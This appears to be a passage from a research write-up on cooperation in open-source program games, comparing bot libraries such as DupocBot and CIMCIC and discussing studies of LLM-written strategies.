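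In every fully cooperative equilibrium in the library at full transparency, both players choose DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9. DupocBot stops other programs from exploiting the friendlier ones. DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot, and OBot earns 3 against TitForTatBot, but both earn 0 against DupocBot.

The outcomes also imply that without DupocBot, the remaining seven programs would have no fully cooperative equilibrium. DefectBot or OBot can profitably exploit any mix of CooperateBot, TitForTatBot, DBot and EBot. To prevent this, both players would have to include OBot or CupodBot in their mix, but these two programs defect against each other and against their own copies. Full transparency is therefore not enough for full cooperation, even when several of the programs can predict their opponents.

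Adding programs to the library can also change how often populations reach full cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues tested a ten-program library that included DupocTrollBot, which defects against DupocBot and cooperates with every other program, including DefectBot. This gives DefectBot an advantage over DupocBot, and the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell from 100% to 97.5%. Adding two more programs brought it back to 100%. One of them, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. It acts like DupocBot against all eight original programs, but DupocTrollBot cooperates with it.

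The prompts had a similar effect in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. Prompting ChatGPT-4o to criticise and rewrite its strategies for the same game made aggressive players more cooperative, and they earned 2.20 per round against each other instead of 1.81. But cooperative players now earned 2.53 against them, so a large aggressive population could no longer keep cooperative players out.

One model, given three different instructions, wrote the programs in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's pool. In their earlier matches, the programs made little use of the opponent's code after the first meta-round. If the programs in the population study were similar, we can infer little from that study about what would happen in a pool with a reliable conditional cooperator like DupocBot. A simple way to find out would be to add a handwritten program of that kind to the pool.
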